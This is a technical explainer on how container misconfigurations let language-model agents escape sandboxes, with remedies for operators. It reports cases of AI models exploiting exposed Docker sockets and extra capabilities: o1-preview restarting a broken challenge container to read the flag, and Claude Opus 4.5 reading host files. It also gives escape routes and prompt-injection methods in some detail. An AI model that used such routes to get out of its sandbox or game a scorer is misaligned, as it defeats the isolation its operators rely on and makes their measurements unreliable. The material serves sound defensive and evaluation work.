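# Container misconfigurations that language-model agents exploit

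## What separates a containerised agent from the machine it runs on

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, usually including a shell. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, processes and network rules. Sandboxes are usually built with containers. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the machine. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this restriction and controls memory, files and devices. A container shares the kernel of its host, the physical or virtual machine it runs on.

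The separation between a containerised agent and its host machine depends on settings, which operators sometimes get wrong. A misconfiguration is a setting that gives the agent access its operators did not intend, even though every program works as designed. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) cite system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, describing cases where models explored their surroundings and used exposed control interfaces or over-permissive mounts to reach a goal.

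### One evaluation run from start to finish

Evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, are a good place to see how the pieces fit together because one program, the evaluation harness, controls every step. One such harness is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

A run begins with a configuration file in which the task author specifies the container's software image, the directories it can see and the network it joins. Inspect uses Docker, the standard program for creating containers, to build a new container from this file for every sample (one task item given to the model). A mistake in the file can undo the isolation before the model produces any output. If the file makes a host directory writable, the agent can change files on the host. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation describes how the agent could then rewrite the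 configuration file itself, so that later samples start with more privileges than intended. Inspect therefore refuses writable host mounts unless the task author opts in. This check covers only mounts, so a privileged container, a host device or a Docker socket in the same file can still expose the host.

When the author supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from every network. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that disabled the network, and Docker Compose, the tool that reads such files, allows outbound internet access by default. An author who adds a custom file only to raise a memory limit can therefore give the agent internet access unintentionally.

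The model runs outside the container. The harness sends the conversation to wherever the model is hosted and receives back a request for a shell command. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a distinguishing feature of the design. Calling the model requires a credential, which can also be kept outside the container. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on its own platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk's trusted runner makes all the model calls, while the sandbox holds neither a model key nor the address of the gateway. If someone placed a key in the container for convenience, the agent could read it and make calls that the harness never records.

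The harness then runs the command inside the container as some user. If the default user is root, the administrator account, the agent has root inside the container. UK AISI notes that even when there is a sandbox, the tools' own code runs in the evaluation process, and only the work they request through the sandbox interface runs inside the container. A careless custom tool that executes the model's text directly would therefore run it next to the harness, with access to the harness's files and network.

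The output returns as text and is added to the conversation. Inspect truncates it at 10 MB by default. This channel crosses the container boundary by design, and UK AISI has identified a future risk that sandboxed agents might use injection attacks on it to reach the harness's Python code.

Finally, a scorer checks the result. Some scorers only compare the model's answer with a stored string, which never has to enter the container. Others run tests in the sandbox, and an agent that can read the hidden tests or the reference solution no longer has to solve the task. METR recommends keeping such material in a separate container with no network. The harness can still reach that container through the management interface of Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, but the agent cannot reach it over the network.

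Inspect's Docker support by default allows twice as many simultaneous sandboxes as there are processors, so an agent usually shares the machine with other sandboxes. On Hawk, network rules separate the samples, which run in a shared Kubernetes namespace. METR warns users that the namespace does not by itself isolate them.

### The kernel features that make a container

Docker builds a container from separate Linux kernel features, each of which controls a different kind of access, so an operator can remove one and leave a container that still looks normal.

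**Namespaces** restrict what processes can see. A process in a container cannot list or signal processes in another container or on the host, and it has its own network interfaces. Containers on the same host can still exchange traffic unless someone restricts it, and Docker's security documentation compares them to physical machines on a common Ethernet switch. Docker has no namespace for some parts of the system, such as the system clock and the kernel's store of keys, so other mechanisms have to guard them.

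**Control groups** limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They stop one container from exhausting the host's resources but don't prevent it from reading another container's data.

**Capabilities** are units of root's authority that an operator can switch on and off separately. In traditional Unix, a process either runs as root and bypasses all the kernel's permission checks, or is subject to them. Linux has divided root's authority into capabilities since version 2.2, according to the Linux man page *capabilities(7)*, and now has about forty. One lets a process change the system clock, and another lets it load kernel modules. Docker starts a container with a short list of permitted capabilities and drops the rest.

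**System-call filters**, or seccomp, work one level lower. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". One blocked call caused an old container breakout. Docker blocks three others, which belong to a fast input-output interface, because of flaws that let programs break out of containers. The capability rules already block much of the list. For example, the filter blocks the call that attaches a file system, but that call also needs a capability that Docker withholds.

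**Mandatory access control** enforces a policy written by the administrator, regardless of what ordinary file permissions allow. AppArmor and SELinux are the common systems. Docker ships an AppArmor template and describes such policies as an extra safety net that overlaps considerably with capabilities.

Because of these features, root inside a container does not, by default, have root's power over the host. A root process in a container can install software and change any file in the container's own file system. But it lacks the capability to load a kernel module, it cannot see the host's processes, and the host's disk does not appear among its files. Docker can also map the container's root to an unprivileged user on the host, but it leaves this feature off by default. Without the mapping, root has the same user number inside and outside the container, so if an operator mounts a host directory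 as writable, the container's root can write to it with root's file permissions.

### Virtual machines, microVMs and user-space kernels

The agent's programs make system calls to the same kernel that enforces all of these restrictions. The documentation of gVisor, an alternative from Google, describes a workload in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters reduce the number of calls an attacker can try, but the attacker can still reach a flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call.

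A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. The agent's programs call this guest kernel, which runs on virtual hardware, and a hypervisor handles the limited set of events that need the host. An agent with complete control of the guest kernel would still have to break the hypervisor to reach the host. The operator must set aside memory in advance for each virtual machine, and each one must boot a full kernel.

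MicroVMs reduce the overhead of a virtual machine by leaving out most of the virtual hardware. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known one, which Amazon Web Services built for "serverless" computing, where a cloud provider runs short jobs for many customers. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) puts Firecracker at roughly 50,000 lines of code and cites its makers' figures of under 5 MB of memory overhead and 125 milliseconds to start running an application. On the host, another restricted process, called the jailer, encloses Firecracker itself.

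gVisor does without a guest Linux. It places a user-space kernel, an ordinary program with the name Sentry, between the workload and the host, and the Sentry reimplements the Linux system calls. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and answers, and the host kernel never hears of the request. Some requests do require the host, for example to wait for another process. The Sentry then makes its own call from a restricted set; it never passes the program's call through. To break out, an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, which share no code.

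*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the engines behind commercial agent sandboxes and analyses what a newly discovered flaw in the host kernel would mean under each one. The first row refers to runc, the program Docker normally uses to start containers.

| Arrangement | What answers the agent's system calls | Consequence of a host-kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (runc) | The host kernel; one product, Daytona, exposed all of its 400-plus calls | The agent can reach every flaw that is open to an unprivileged process |
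| gVisor | The Sentry, which can itself make 84 different host calls | Generally out of reach, apart from the few calls that go on to the host |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | The host is at risk only if the virtual machine monitor has a flaw too |

The ranking is not absolute. *AI Code Sandboxes* also found that escape-class flaws were publicly recorded in two of three microVM engines within about four months. gVisor's developers, who have a product to defend, argue in their *Security Model* that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system more or less secure, because so much depends on the support code around it.

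A second kernel protects against flaws in the first, but for the weaknesses that concern agents, a more important limit is that it does not remove access the operator has granted. If the configuration maps a host directory into a gVisor sandbox, programs inside can use that directory, and gVisor's developers state that an attacker keeps whatever access the sandbox's configuration provides. The same is true of a folder shared with a virtual machine, or a password left inside it.

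All these arrangements are in use, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's chat product runs code in gVisor, its coding tool relies on restrictions built into the user's operating system, and its desktop assistant runs code in a full virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues observe that much of the open-source agent ecosystem relies on standard Docker isolation for performance and compatibility. Even on Hawk, at the standard isolation level, a container that the task's author defined without naming a runtime uses runc, and so shares the host's kernel, unless the operator has chosen another default.

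### An intruder who starts inside

Container security developed in response to a different threat from the one agents pose. Docker's documentation is written for programs such as web servers, which their owners trust but outsiders might subvert. An outsider must first find a flaw in the server to run any code, and then find a way out of the container. Many attacks fail at the first stage, so the container is a second line of defence.

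An agent does not have to break in, because its operators give it the shell it needs to do its job. Marchand and colleagues therefore assume initial access in their threat model and ask only whether the agent can leave its sandbox. Advice that is sound for web servers is much less useful for agents as a result. Docker considers containers "quite secure", especially when the processes in them do not run as root. But UK AISI tells evaluators not to rely on a non-root user to contain an adversarial model, since a capable model may obtain root in its container anyway.

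A model can exploit a misconfigured container without being malicious. Anthropic describes three kinds of risk: users give harmful instructions, agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and outsiders attack through the files and web pages that an agent reads. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It also reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The container's settings block or allow a command in the same way, whichever of these led to it.

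### Misconfiguration, vulnerability, escape

A vulnerability, unlike a misconfiguration, is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program was designed to prevent. The standard example of a misconfiguration comes from a 2024 security exercise involving OpenAI's o1 model. Marchand and colleagues recount that o1 scanned the network, found that the evaluation host had left Docker's control interface open, and used the interface to start containers and read protected files. Docker itself worked as designed. In a 2026 case reported by the trade publication Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model exploited a vulnerability instead. They got out of an isolated sandbox through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the program's maker, in a package proxy, which is an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need not contact public registries.

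An operator can fix a misconfiguration immediately by changing a setting, but a vulnerability needs a patch, and a zero-day doesn't have one yet. A misconfiguration can also make a vulnerability exploitable. A capability the container doesn't need may do no harm until someone discovers a kernel flaw that only a process with that capability can trigger. Docker lists this combination among the main risks of running containers.

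A container escape means gaining the ability to read, write or run things on the host from inside the container. In SandboxEscapeBench, a test that Marchand and colleagues built, the agent succeeds when it reads a file on the host that lies outside all of the container's namespaces. A boundary crossing is broader and covers reaching anything outside the intended sandbox, with or without an escape. Anthropic describes a crossing that involved no escape from the virtual machine. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Anthropic's desktop assistant to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own web address, which the network rules had to allow.

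### Six weaknesses

Six weaknesses recur when agents cross these boundaries, and each removes a particular one.

- **Exposed container-runtime socket:** the agent can reach the endpoint that controls Docker or a similar runtime and order a new container with full access to the disk, which removes the boundary to the host.
- **Privileged container:** a single flag at start-up lifts most of the kernel restrictions described above, and with them the boundary to the host.
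- **Excess Linux capabilities:** the operator grants one or more of root's separate powers beyond what the task needs, and some of them, such as loading kernel modules, are enough to remove the boundary to the host.
- **Host path mount:** a directory or file of the host appears inside the container, which removes the boundary to the host for that path and, if other sandboxes use the same path, the boundary to neighbouring workloads.
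- **Shared credentials:** a key or password within the agent's reach also works for other runs or internal services, which removes the boundary to neighbouring workloads.
- **Unrestricted egress:** traffic can leave the sandbox (egress) for any address, which removes the boundary to the outside network.

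## Exposed container-runtime sockets

When someone types a Docker command, a small client program sends it to the Docker daemon, which runs in the background on the host and carries it out. To start a container, the daemon prepares the file system, has the kernel set up the namespaces and control groups, and launches the process. The client's requests follow a published format, Docker's API, and the daemon listens for them at an endpoint called the container-runtime socket. Any program that can reach this socket can send the same requests as the client.

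### Why access to the daemon amounts to root on the host

The daemon normally runs as root because attaching file systems and configuring network interfaces require privileges that ordinary users lack. A request to start a container can share any host directory with it, including the top-level directory, which contains every file on the machine. Docker does not limit the container's access rights to the shared directory. Anyone who can send requests to the daemon can therefore start a container with the whole host disk attached and writable, and run commands in it as root. They can also request the privileged flag for the container. Docker advises that "only trusted users" should control the daemon.

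The agent can do this without bypassing the restrictions on its own container. The kernel still enforces them, but they do not apply to the daemon, which makes the system calls with its own authority. By default, the daemon gives full control to every client that can connect.

### A socket file or a network port

By default, the Docker daemon listens on a Unix socket, which appears as a file on the host and accepts connections only from local programs. Before version 0.5.2, the daemon listened on a local network port, and a malicious web page could make a user's browser send requests to it. A socket file has an owner and permissions, so the host can restrict who connects. Those permissions give little protection once an operator mounts the file into a container, because root in the container normally passes the same check as root on the host.

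iximiuz Labs' *Docker security introduction* points out that containerd, a lower-level program that Docker relies on, has its own socket. The containerd socket and Docker's are under the same host directory, so an operator who mounts that directory exposes both.

Mounting the socket read-only, as some operators do to limit access, does not stop an agent from using it to create containers. A read-only mount prevents changes to the file system, such as deleting or renaming the socket file. Sending a request does not change the file system, because the kernel passes the data to the daemon, which handles the request as it would if the mount were writable.

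The daemon can also listen on a network port so that other machines can control it. Unless it requires clients to present a certificate, anyone who can reach the port can run Docker commands. Docker warns that even if a firewall keeps other machines out, containers on the same host may still reach the endpoint. From version 27, the daemon refuses to start if its operator has explicitly turned off certificate checks while it accepts remote connections. The rule exempts connections from the host to itself, which a container that shares the host's network namespace can also make. Certificates also give no protection if the agent can read the client's certificate.

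### Why harnesses and developer tools expose it

Some tasks need several machines, such as a hacking exercise in which the agent attacks a target. If the harness itself runs in a container, the easiest way for it to start the target is to use the host's daemon, which creates the new container as a sibling of the harness's own. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. It tells users who run the tool inside a container, and also want its sandbox, to mount the host's Docker socket so that the tool can start the sandbox as a sibling. The agent's commands should then run in the sibling, which does not need the socket. Any command that runs in the outer container by mistake can use the socket to take over the host.

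Ordinary software work also creates pressure to expose the socket. Many projects build container images, and many test suites start a database or another service in a container. An agent working on such a project needs Docker, and giving it access to the host's Docker takes one line of configuration. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, advises against allowing all sockets but uses the Docker socket as its example of one to allow. Allowing only the Docker socket is little safer, because an agent can reach the host through that socket alone.

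Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that allowing the Docker socket through the sandbox would "effectively grant access to the host system". Docker does not work inside that sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it.

Marchand and colleagues rank escaping through an exposed daemon among the easiest escapes in their benchmark, and estimate that a security professional would need less than half an hour for an escape at that level. They say such settings arise in developer tools, improvised evaluation harnesses and fast-changing agent prototypes.

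### The broken challenge in OpenAI's 2024 tests

A bug in the test disrupted the 2024 exercise in which an OpenAI model used an open Docker interface. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must break into deliberately vulnerable software and recover a hidden string called the flag. The model was a version of o1-preview without the released model's additional safety training.

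One challenge required the model to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container, but that container had failed to start. When the model could not connect, it suspected a DNS fault and scanned the network. It found the Docker daemon's API on the evaluation host, a virtual machine. The model used the API to list the running containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it had not started. It then used the API to start a new copy of the challenge container with a start-up command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the container's logs.

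This took little hacking skill, because once the model had found the daemon, it needed only ordinary Docker administration. OpenAI reported that this version of the model solved roughly 43% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7% of the professional ones when given 12 attempts at each.

OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It also said the behaviour showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model acquired more resources to achieve an otherwise impossible goal. OpenAI reports no attempt to read the host's other files, though control of the daemon would normally have allowed that.

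OpenAI added that its infrastructure remained secure and did not rely on container isolation or the virtual machine for security. That may well be true of everything outside the virtual machine, but the exposed daemon still made the measurement unreliable, because a scorer that checked only the flag would have recorded an exploit the model never carried out.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports none of this "reward hacking" by the final o1 model on cybersecurity tasks, where the term means succeeding by a shortcut the testers did not intend. But an agent can only use a daemon it can reach, so the difference could be due to repaired infrastructure or to a change in the model.

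### An attacker's agent and a mounted socket

*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker used an agent. Sysdig, which sells security monitoring for containers, observed the intrusion on 29 May 2026. It started with a vulnerability in marimo, a browser-based notebook server for writing and running code. The server did not properly check who was connecting to its terminal, so the attacker obtained a shell inside the application's container.

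From there the attacker checked for several ways out of the container. A kernel flaw it tested for was not reachable, but the host's Docker socket was mounted in the container. The attacker used the socket to create several privileged containers with the host's disk attached, then read the host's password hashes and an SSH private key, which can be used to log in to other machines. It reused a container image already on the host, so blocking downloads from image registries would not have stopped the attack.

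The attacker got secrets from the cluster using a Kubernetes service-account token that was also in the application's container. Programs use these tokens to identify themselves to the cluster, and this token's account had permission to read stored secrets. The attacker used it to obtain database passwords, cloud keys and an OpenAI API key. Removing the Docker socket would have protected the host but not these credentials. Clark writes that the attacker took the cluster's "entire Secret store", but the detailed description of the attack shows the attacker reading the secrets in only one namespace.

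Sysdig inferred that a language model was in control, but Clark does not identify the model or the software that ran it. The best evidence is that the attacker's client followed an instruction planted in an error message and sent a request to the address it mentioned. A human would probably have skipped over the instruction, and a fixed script would have had no reason to follow it, although a program that automatically follows links might have requested the address. Clark also points to encoded commands, a test of the delivery method before its use, and markers that divided the output into sections, but these are weaker evidence because human attackers write scripts with the same features. The attacker also chose new methods in response to earlier results, which fits a language model better, but a skilled person with good tools could do that too.

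The planted messages suggest that Sysdig was running the server as a decoy. If so, Sysdig chose the weak configuration itself, and the case is evidence of what attackers now attempt but not of how often real servers have a mounted socket. Clark acknowledges that the techniques were well known but says the agent's ability to choose among them without a human is new.

### Pillar Security's finding and the vendors' replies

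A daemon can also provide a way out of a sandbox that does not use containers. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI are coding agents that run on a developer's computer. On a Mac, they can confine the agent's commands with Seatbelt, a restriction system built into macOS. The three agents' Seatbelt profiles block everything the vendor has not specifically allowed, which is the stricter way to write a profile. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for Pillar Security, reports a way around all three sandboxes.

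The route goes through Docker Desktop, the usual way to run Docker on a Mac. Docker Desktop runs the daemon and its containers in a Linux virtual machine and shares the user's files with that machine. Seatbelt limits which operations the Mac's kernel allows the agent's own processes, but it doesn't limit what Docker does for them. With network access on, an agent could reach the Docker socket and start a privileged container in the virtual machine. From that container, it could use Docker Desktop's file-sharing channel to read and write the user's entire home directory. In the demonstration, Lisichkin changed a start-up file there so a program ran outside the sandbox each time the user opened a terminal.

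The demonstration gave the agent explicit instructions. Lisichkin argues that an attacker could hide the same instructions in a README file or a code comment, but does not report how often the agents would follow them.

| Product | What had to be on, besides Docker Desktop | Vendor's reply, as Lisichkin reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Network access for commands that run automatically in the sandbox | A high-severity flaw, which Cursor fixed |
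| Codex CLI | Network access, which is off by default | Unintended, but dependent on configuration; OpenAI paid for the report, filed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| Gemini CLI | The sandbox, whose default Mac profile already allows network access | Not a bug, because the documentation covers the risks |

NIST later catalogued Cursor's flaw in *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), which lists a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, assigned by GitHub, and a fix in version 3.0.0. According to the entry, the exploit requires the Dev Containers CLI to be installed, a condition Lisichkin's account doesn't mention. The entry also confirms that the agent could run commands on the host with the user's privileges, without a further permission prompt.

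OpenAI argued that Codex denies access to Unix sockets unless the user's active profile explicitly allows one. But according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this rule belongs to an optional network proxy that is off by default. If the user turns on network access without the proxy, commands get "unrestricted direct outbound access". Lisichkin notes that macOS treats a connection to the Docker socket as a network operation, and the launch settings in the published test turn on the network but not the proxy. On that reading, a developer who enabled the network only to install packages would also have given the agent access to Docker, without allowing any socket by name. OpenAI may have been referring to a newer permissions system with stricter rules. It is right that Codex's default settings do not expose the socket, because they leave the network off.

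Google's position is harder to defend if its team was referring to the sandboxing page of its documentation. The security notes on that page say that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks" and recommend the most restrictive profile that still allows the work. They do not mention that an agent might reach the Docker daemon, or that having Docker Desktop installed puts the home directory within the agent's reach. Anthropic's warning identifies the socket and states the consequence of giving an agent access to it.

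Cursor's classification seems the best of the three. Someone who allows the Docker socket by name, after a warning like Anthropic's, has accepted a documented risk. But turning on a sandbox and network access does not mean agreeing to share a home directory, and the vendor is better placed than the user to know that those settings lead to sharing it.

Pillar has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells a product that monitors how agents interact with other software on developers' machines. Its summary of the research is also less precise than Lisichkin's detailed post. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists the shared Docker finding as fixed and gives Cursor's advisory number, but the detailed post reports a fix only from Cursor.

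### Removing the socket, or limiting what it can do

The simplest remedy is to deny the agent access to the socket. A harness that runs outside the sandbox can start every container a task needs, including the targets, before the agent's first command. The operator should also check that the agent cannot reach a daemon over the network, as it did in OpenAI's test. On a developer's machine, the sandbox has to block the local socket even when it allows internet access. This remedy fails only when the task requires Docker. For that case, Anthropic suggests running only the Docker commands outside the sandbox. Security then depends on someone examining each command, and a user who approves all Docker commands in advance gives the agent access to the daemon again.

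A filtering proxy is a compromise in which only the proxy has access to the real socket, and it forwards only the requests its rules permit. Docker advises anyone who lets a web server create containers to check the parameters with particular care, and the same applies here. A rule that allows container creation without checking the parameters also allows a container with the host's disk attached. Checking only the mounted directories would not have stopped Lisichkin's method, because the container mounted a directory that the sandbox already permitted and reached the rest through the privileged flag. Even a read-only proxy can leak passwords from other containers' settings and logs. Filtering works best when the agent needs a few predictable operations, such as restarting one known container.

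Rootless mode runs the daemon as an ordinary user, so an agent that controls the daemon gets that user's access to the host instead of root's. On a server, the operator can run the daemon under an account that owns only the sandboxes, though the agent could still interfere with every other sandbox under the same daemon. On a laptop, the benefit is much smaller if the daemon runs under the developer's own account, because that account usually owns the source code and SSH keys.

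The most complete remedy for tasks that need Docker is to run a separate daemon inside a virtual machine. The agent can then build images, start containers and even become root in the virtual machine without controlling the host's daemon. Marchand and colleagues use a similar layout to test escapes safely. They give each sample a virtual machine with its own container runtime, while the harness stays outside and sends commands in. An agent that breaks out of its container is then still inside a virtual machine that holds only the test.

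The virtual machine must not contain anything that would let the agent escape it, or anything else the agent should not have. Docker Desktop ran its daemon in a virtual machine but shared the user's files with it, which made Lisichkin's escape possible. Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape paths while developing their benchmark, two of which used default SSH credentials in the virtual-machine layer. They replaced the keys and disabled password logins. Each agent also needs its own virtual machine, since agents that share a daemon can control one another's containers. Some operators avoid this overhead by running the second daemon inside an ordinary container, but that usually requires the privileged flag, which removes most of the container's protection.

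## Privileged containers and excess Linux capabilities

The privileged flag gives a container nearly the same power over the host as a root process running directly on it. An operator turns it on with a single option when starting the container. Karlsson's *docs: clarify what the --privileged flag does*, a change to Docker's reference manual, lists seven effects:

- The container receives every Linux capability.
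- Docker's system-call filter no longer applies.
- Docker's AppArmor profile no longer applies.
- The SELinux label that confines the container no longer applies.
- The container can use every device on the host, including the disks.
- The container can write to `/sys`, a directory of kernel settings for devices and drivers.
- The container can write to the control-group files, which hold its resource limits.

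The `--privileged` flag leaves the namespaces in place, so the container still has its own process list, files and network, and looks normal from inside. But the host's disk is also visible as a device, and a process with every capability can mount it and change any file on it. An ordinary container lacks the capability needed to mount the disk, and its system-call filter and AppArmor profile would each block the mount as well. The flag grants the capability and removes the filter and the profile. According to the manual, a privileged container is "not a securely sandboxed process". Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional would need less than ten minutes to escape from one.

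When a container runs with `--privileged`, Docker drops the AppArmor profile unless the operator has named one explicitly, so someone who needs the flag can keep that layer. The safeguard is weak because the flag also grants the capability to change access-control policy. Running the container under a rootless engine helps more. Red Hat explains that capabilities in a rootless container apply only within its user namespace, a set of user accounts separate from the host's.

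### Reading a capability mask

The kernel numbers the capabilities from 0 and uses a row of bits, called a mask, to record which ones a process has. Bit 0 stands for capability 0, bit 1 for capability 1, and so on. A bit is 1 if the process has that capability. Tools print the mask in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits.

raesene (2017), in *Linux capabilities and when to drop all*, printed the mask of a root process in an ordinary Docker container and got a80425fb. The names and numbers below come from Morgan and Kjeldaas's *linux/capability.h*, the kernel source file that defines them. The kernel puts the prefix CAP_ before each name.

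| Digit | In binary | Capabilities, with their bit numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1010 | SETFCAP (31), AUDIT_WRITE (29) | 2 |
| 8 | 1000 | MKNOD (27) | 1 |
| 0 | 0000 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | SYS_CHROOT (18) | 1 |
| 2 | 0010 | NET_RAW (13) | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | NET_BIND_SERVICE (10), SETPCAP (8) | 2 |
| f | 1111 | SETUID (7), SETGID (6), KILL (5), FSETID (4) | 4 |
| b | 1011 | FOWNER (3), DAC_OVERRIDE (1), CHOWN (0) | 3 |

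The total is 14 capabilities. Docker's *Running containers* still lists the same 14 as defaults, along with 27 that an operator can add, for 41 in all. The full capability mask is therefore 1ffffffffff, with ten f's for bits 0 to 39 and a leading 1 for bit 40.

In 2017 the full capability mask was 3fffffffff, which represents 38 capabilities. Kernel developers have since added three more, for performance monitoring, BPF (small programs that run inside the kernel), and saving and restoring running processes. All three cover work that previously required the much broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The count has not changed recently. Hallyn's *capabilities update for v7.3* (2026) contains one patch, which only corrects comments.

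One changed digit in a container's capability mask can be enough for an escape. In a run that Marchand and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the mask a80425ff in its container. The last digit is f instead of b, which adds bit 2, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH. The usual decoding tool was missing, so the agent tested the bits one at a time, recognised the extra capability and used it to read the protected file on the host.

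Earlier in the run, the agent had created a device file for the host's disk, which the default CAP_MKNOD permits, but the kernel blocked it from opening the disk. Marchand and colleagues describe the container as privileged in their summary, but the capability mask and the blocked access both indicate an ordinary container with one capability added.

An auditor can make the same check on a sandbox, but the kernel keeps several capability masks for each process. It uses the effective mask for permission checks, while the bounding mask limits what the process can gain by running another program. An agent that runs as an ordinary user usually has an effective mask of zero, and only the bounding mask shows what it could have if it became root. The auditor should read both masks from a process that the harness started the same way it starts the agent's commands. Docker accepts the privileged flag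 when it runs a new command in an existing container, so the settings used to create the container don't show whether the agent's commands run with extra privileges.

### Capabilities that undo isolation

The danger of a capability depends partly on whether the container has its own copy of what the capability controls. CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a process change network interfaces, which normally affects only the container's own network namespace. Loading a kernel module affects the whole host, because every container on it uses the same kernel.

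Any one of four capabilities can let a process escape its container, though one of them also requires a shared process namespace. Marchand and colleagues estimated the times for a professional who knows the techniques and knows that escape is the goal.

| Capability | Legitimate power | Assumption it breaks | Time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Attaching file systems, setting disk quotas, creating namespaces and much other administration | The container can use only the file systems and kernel controls that Docker gave it | 20–30 minutes |
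| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading drivers and other kernel modules | The agent cannot change the kernel that confines it | About 30 minutes |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE, with the host's process namespace | Debugging running programs | The agent cannot see or alter the host's processes | About 10 minutes |
| CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH | Reading any file regardless of its permissions, for example to make backups | The agent can open only files that appear in its own directory tree | 1–2 hours |

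CAP_SYS_ADMIN is the capability operators are most likely to grant for a minor reason. According to the Linux man-pages, it can plausibly be called "the new root", because a vast proportion of the kernel's capability checks depend on it. Changing the container's host name requires it, and so does mounting a disk. Some kernel settings name a program that the kernel runs on the host, outside the container's namespaces, when a certain event occurs. With CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the agent may be able to mount the file system that holds such a setting and change it.

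When an operator grants a capability, Docker also loosens the system-call filter so that the capability works. Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN therefore removes two barriers to mounting a file system. On hosts that use AppArmor, Docker's AppArmor profile still blocks the mount. Operators whose mounts fail may then disable the profile too, which leaves the container close to privileged.

CAP_SYS_MODULE lets a process load kernel modules. Morgan and Kjeldaas describe it as the power to "modify kernel without limit". A module runs as part of the kernel, so none of the container's restrictions apply to it.

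CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH can expose the host's files to a container because it lets a process open a file by an internal identifier instead of a path. The risk is easy to miss because the similarly named CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which Docker grants by default, already bypasses permission checks on reading and writing, though it doesn't allow opening files by identifier. A container hides the host's files by giving its processes a different directory tree, and opening by identifier bypasses that tree. The process needs a starting point on the host's file system, but Docker normally supplies one by placing a few small host files, such as the one with the host name, in each container. Marchand and colleagues trace the technique to a 2014 program that broke out of Docker 0.11. Docker closed that route in version 1.0.0, but an operator who adds the capability reopens it.

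The default set also carries risk. One of Marchand and colleagues' tasks uses a 2017 flaw in the kernel's handling of raw network packets, which a process in a container can exploit if it has CAP_NET_RAW, one of the defaults. Docker recommends removing every capability a program does not explicitly need. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* lists AUDIT_WRITE, MKNOD, SETFCAP and SETPCAP as defaults that most applications can do without. Dropping all 14 defaults is harder when an agent installs software as root, because package managers often change file owners and switch users.

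### Sharing the host's processes or network

Docker can start a container in the host's process namespace. The agent can then see every process on the machine, including those in other containers and perhaps the harness. Their command-line arguments may reveal passwords. Docker also grants containers CAP_KILL by default, which allows sending signals to any process, so the agent may also be able to stop programs on the host unless the AppArmor profile prevents it.

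CAP_SYS_PTRACE makes sharing the host's process namespace much more dangerous, because the agent can then read a host process's memory or insert code into it. In a container with its own process namespace, the capability reaches only the container's processes. Linux also exposes each process's view of the file system through /proc, so access to the host's first process can lead to the host's files.

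A container that shares the host's network namespace gets the host's network interfaces and can connect to services that accept connections only from the machine itself. Operators often leave such services without a password because they assume nothing untrusted can reach them. Network rules that the operator set for the container's separate network also no longer apply to its traffic.

Two otherwise modest capabilities become more serious when a container shares the host's network namespace. CAP_NET_RAW, which Docker grants by default, lets a process capture packets on the host's interfaces, and CAP_NET_ADMIN lets it change the host's firewall and routes. A configuration review that checks capabilities and namespaces separately would miss these combinations.

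### Why evaluations ask for these powers

Docker's manual uses running Docker inside Docker as its example of why the privileged flag exists. The inner daemon has to mount file systems, create namespaces and manage control groups, and no single capability covers all of that. No narrow set of permissions lets a full Docker daemon run inside an ordinary Docker container and leaves the isolation intact. If the task only builds images, a rootless builder such as BuildKit can work without the flag, though it usually needs a looser system-call filter and AppArmor profile. Tasks that need the whole daemon should run in a virtual machine.

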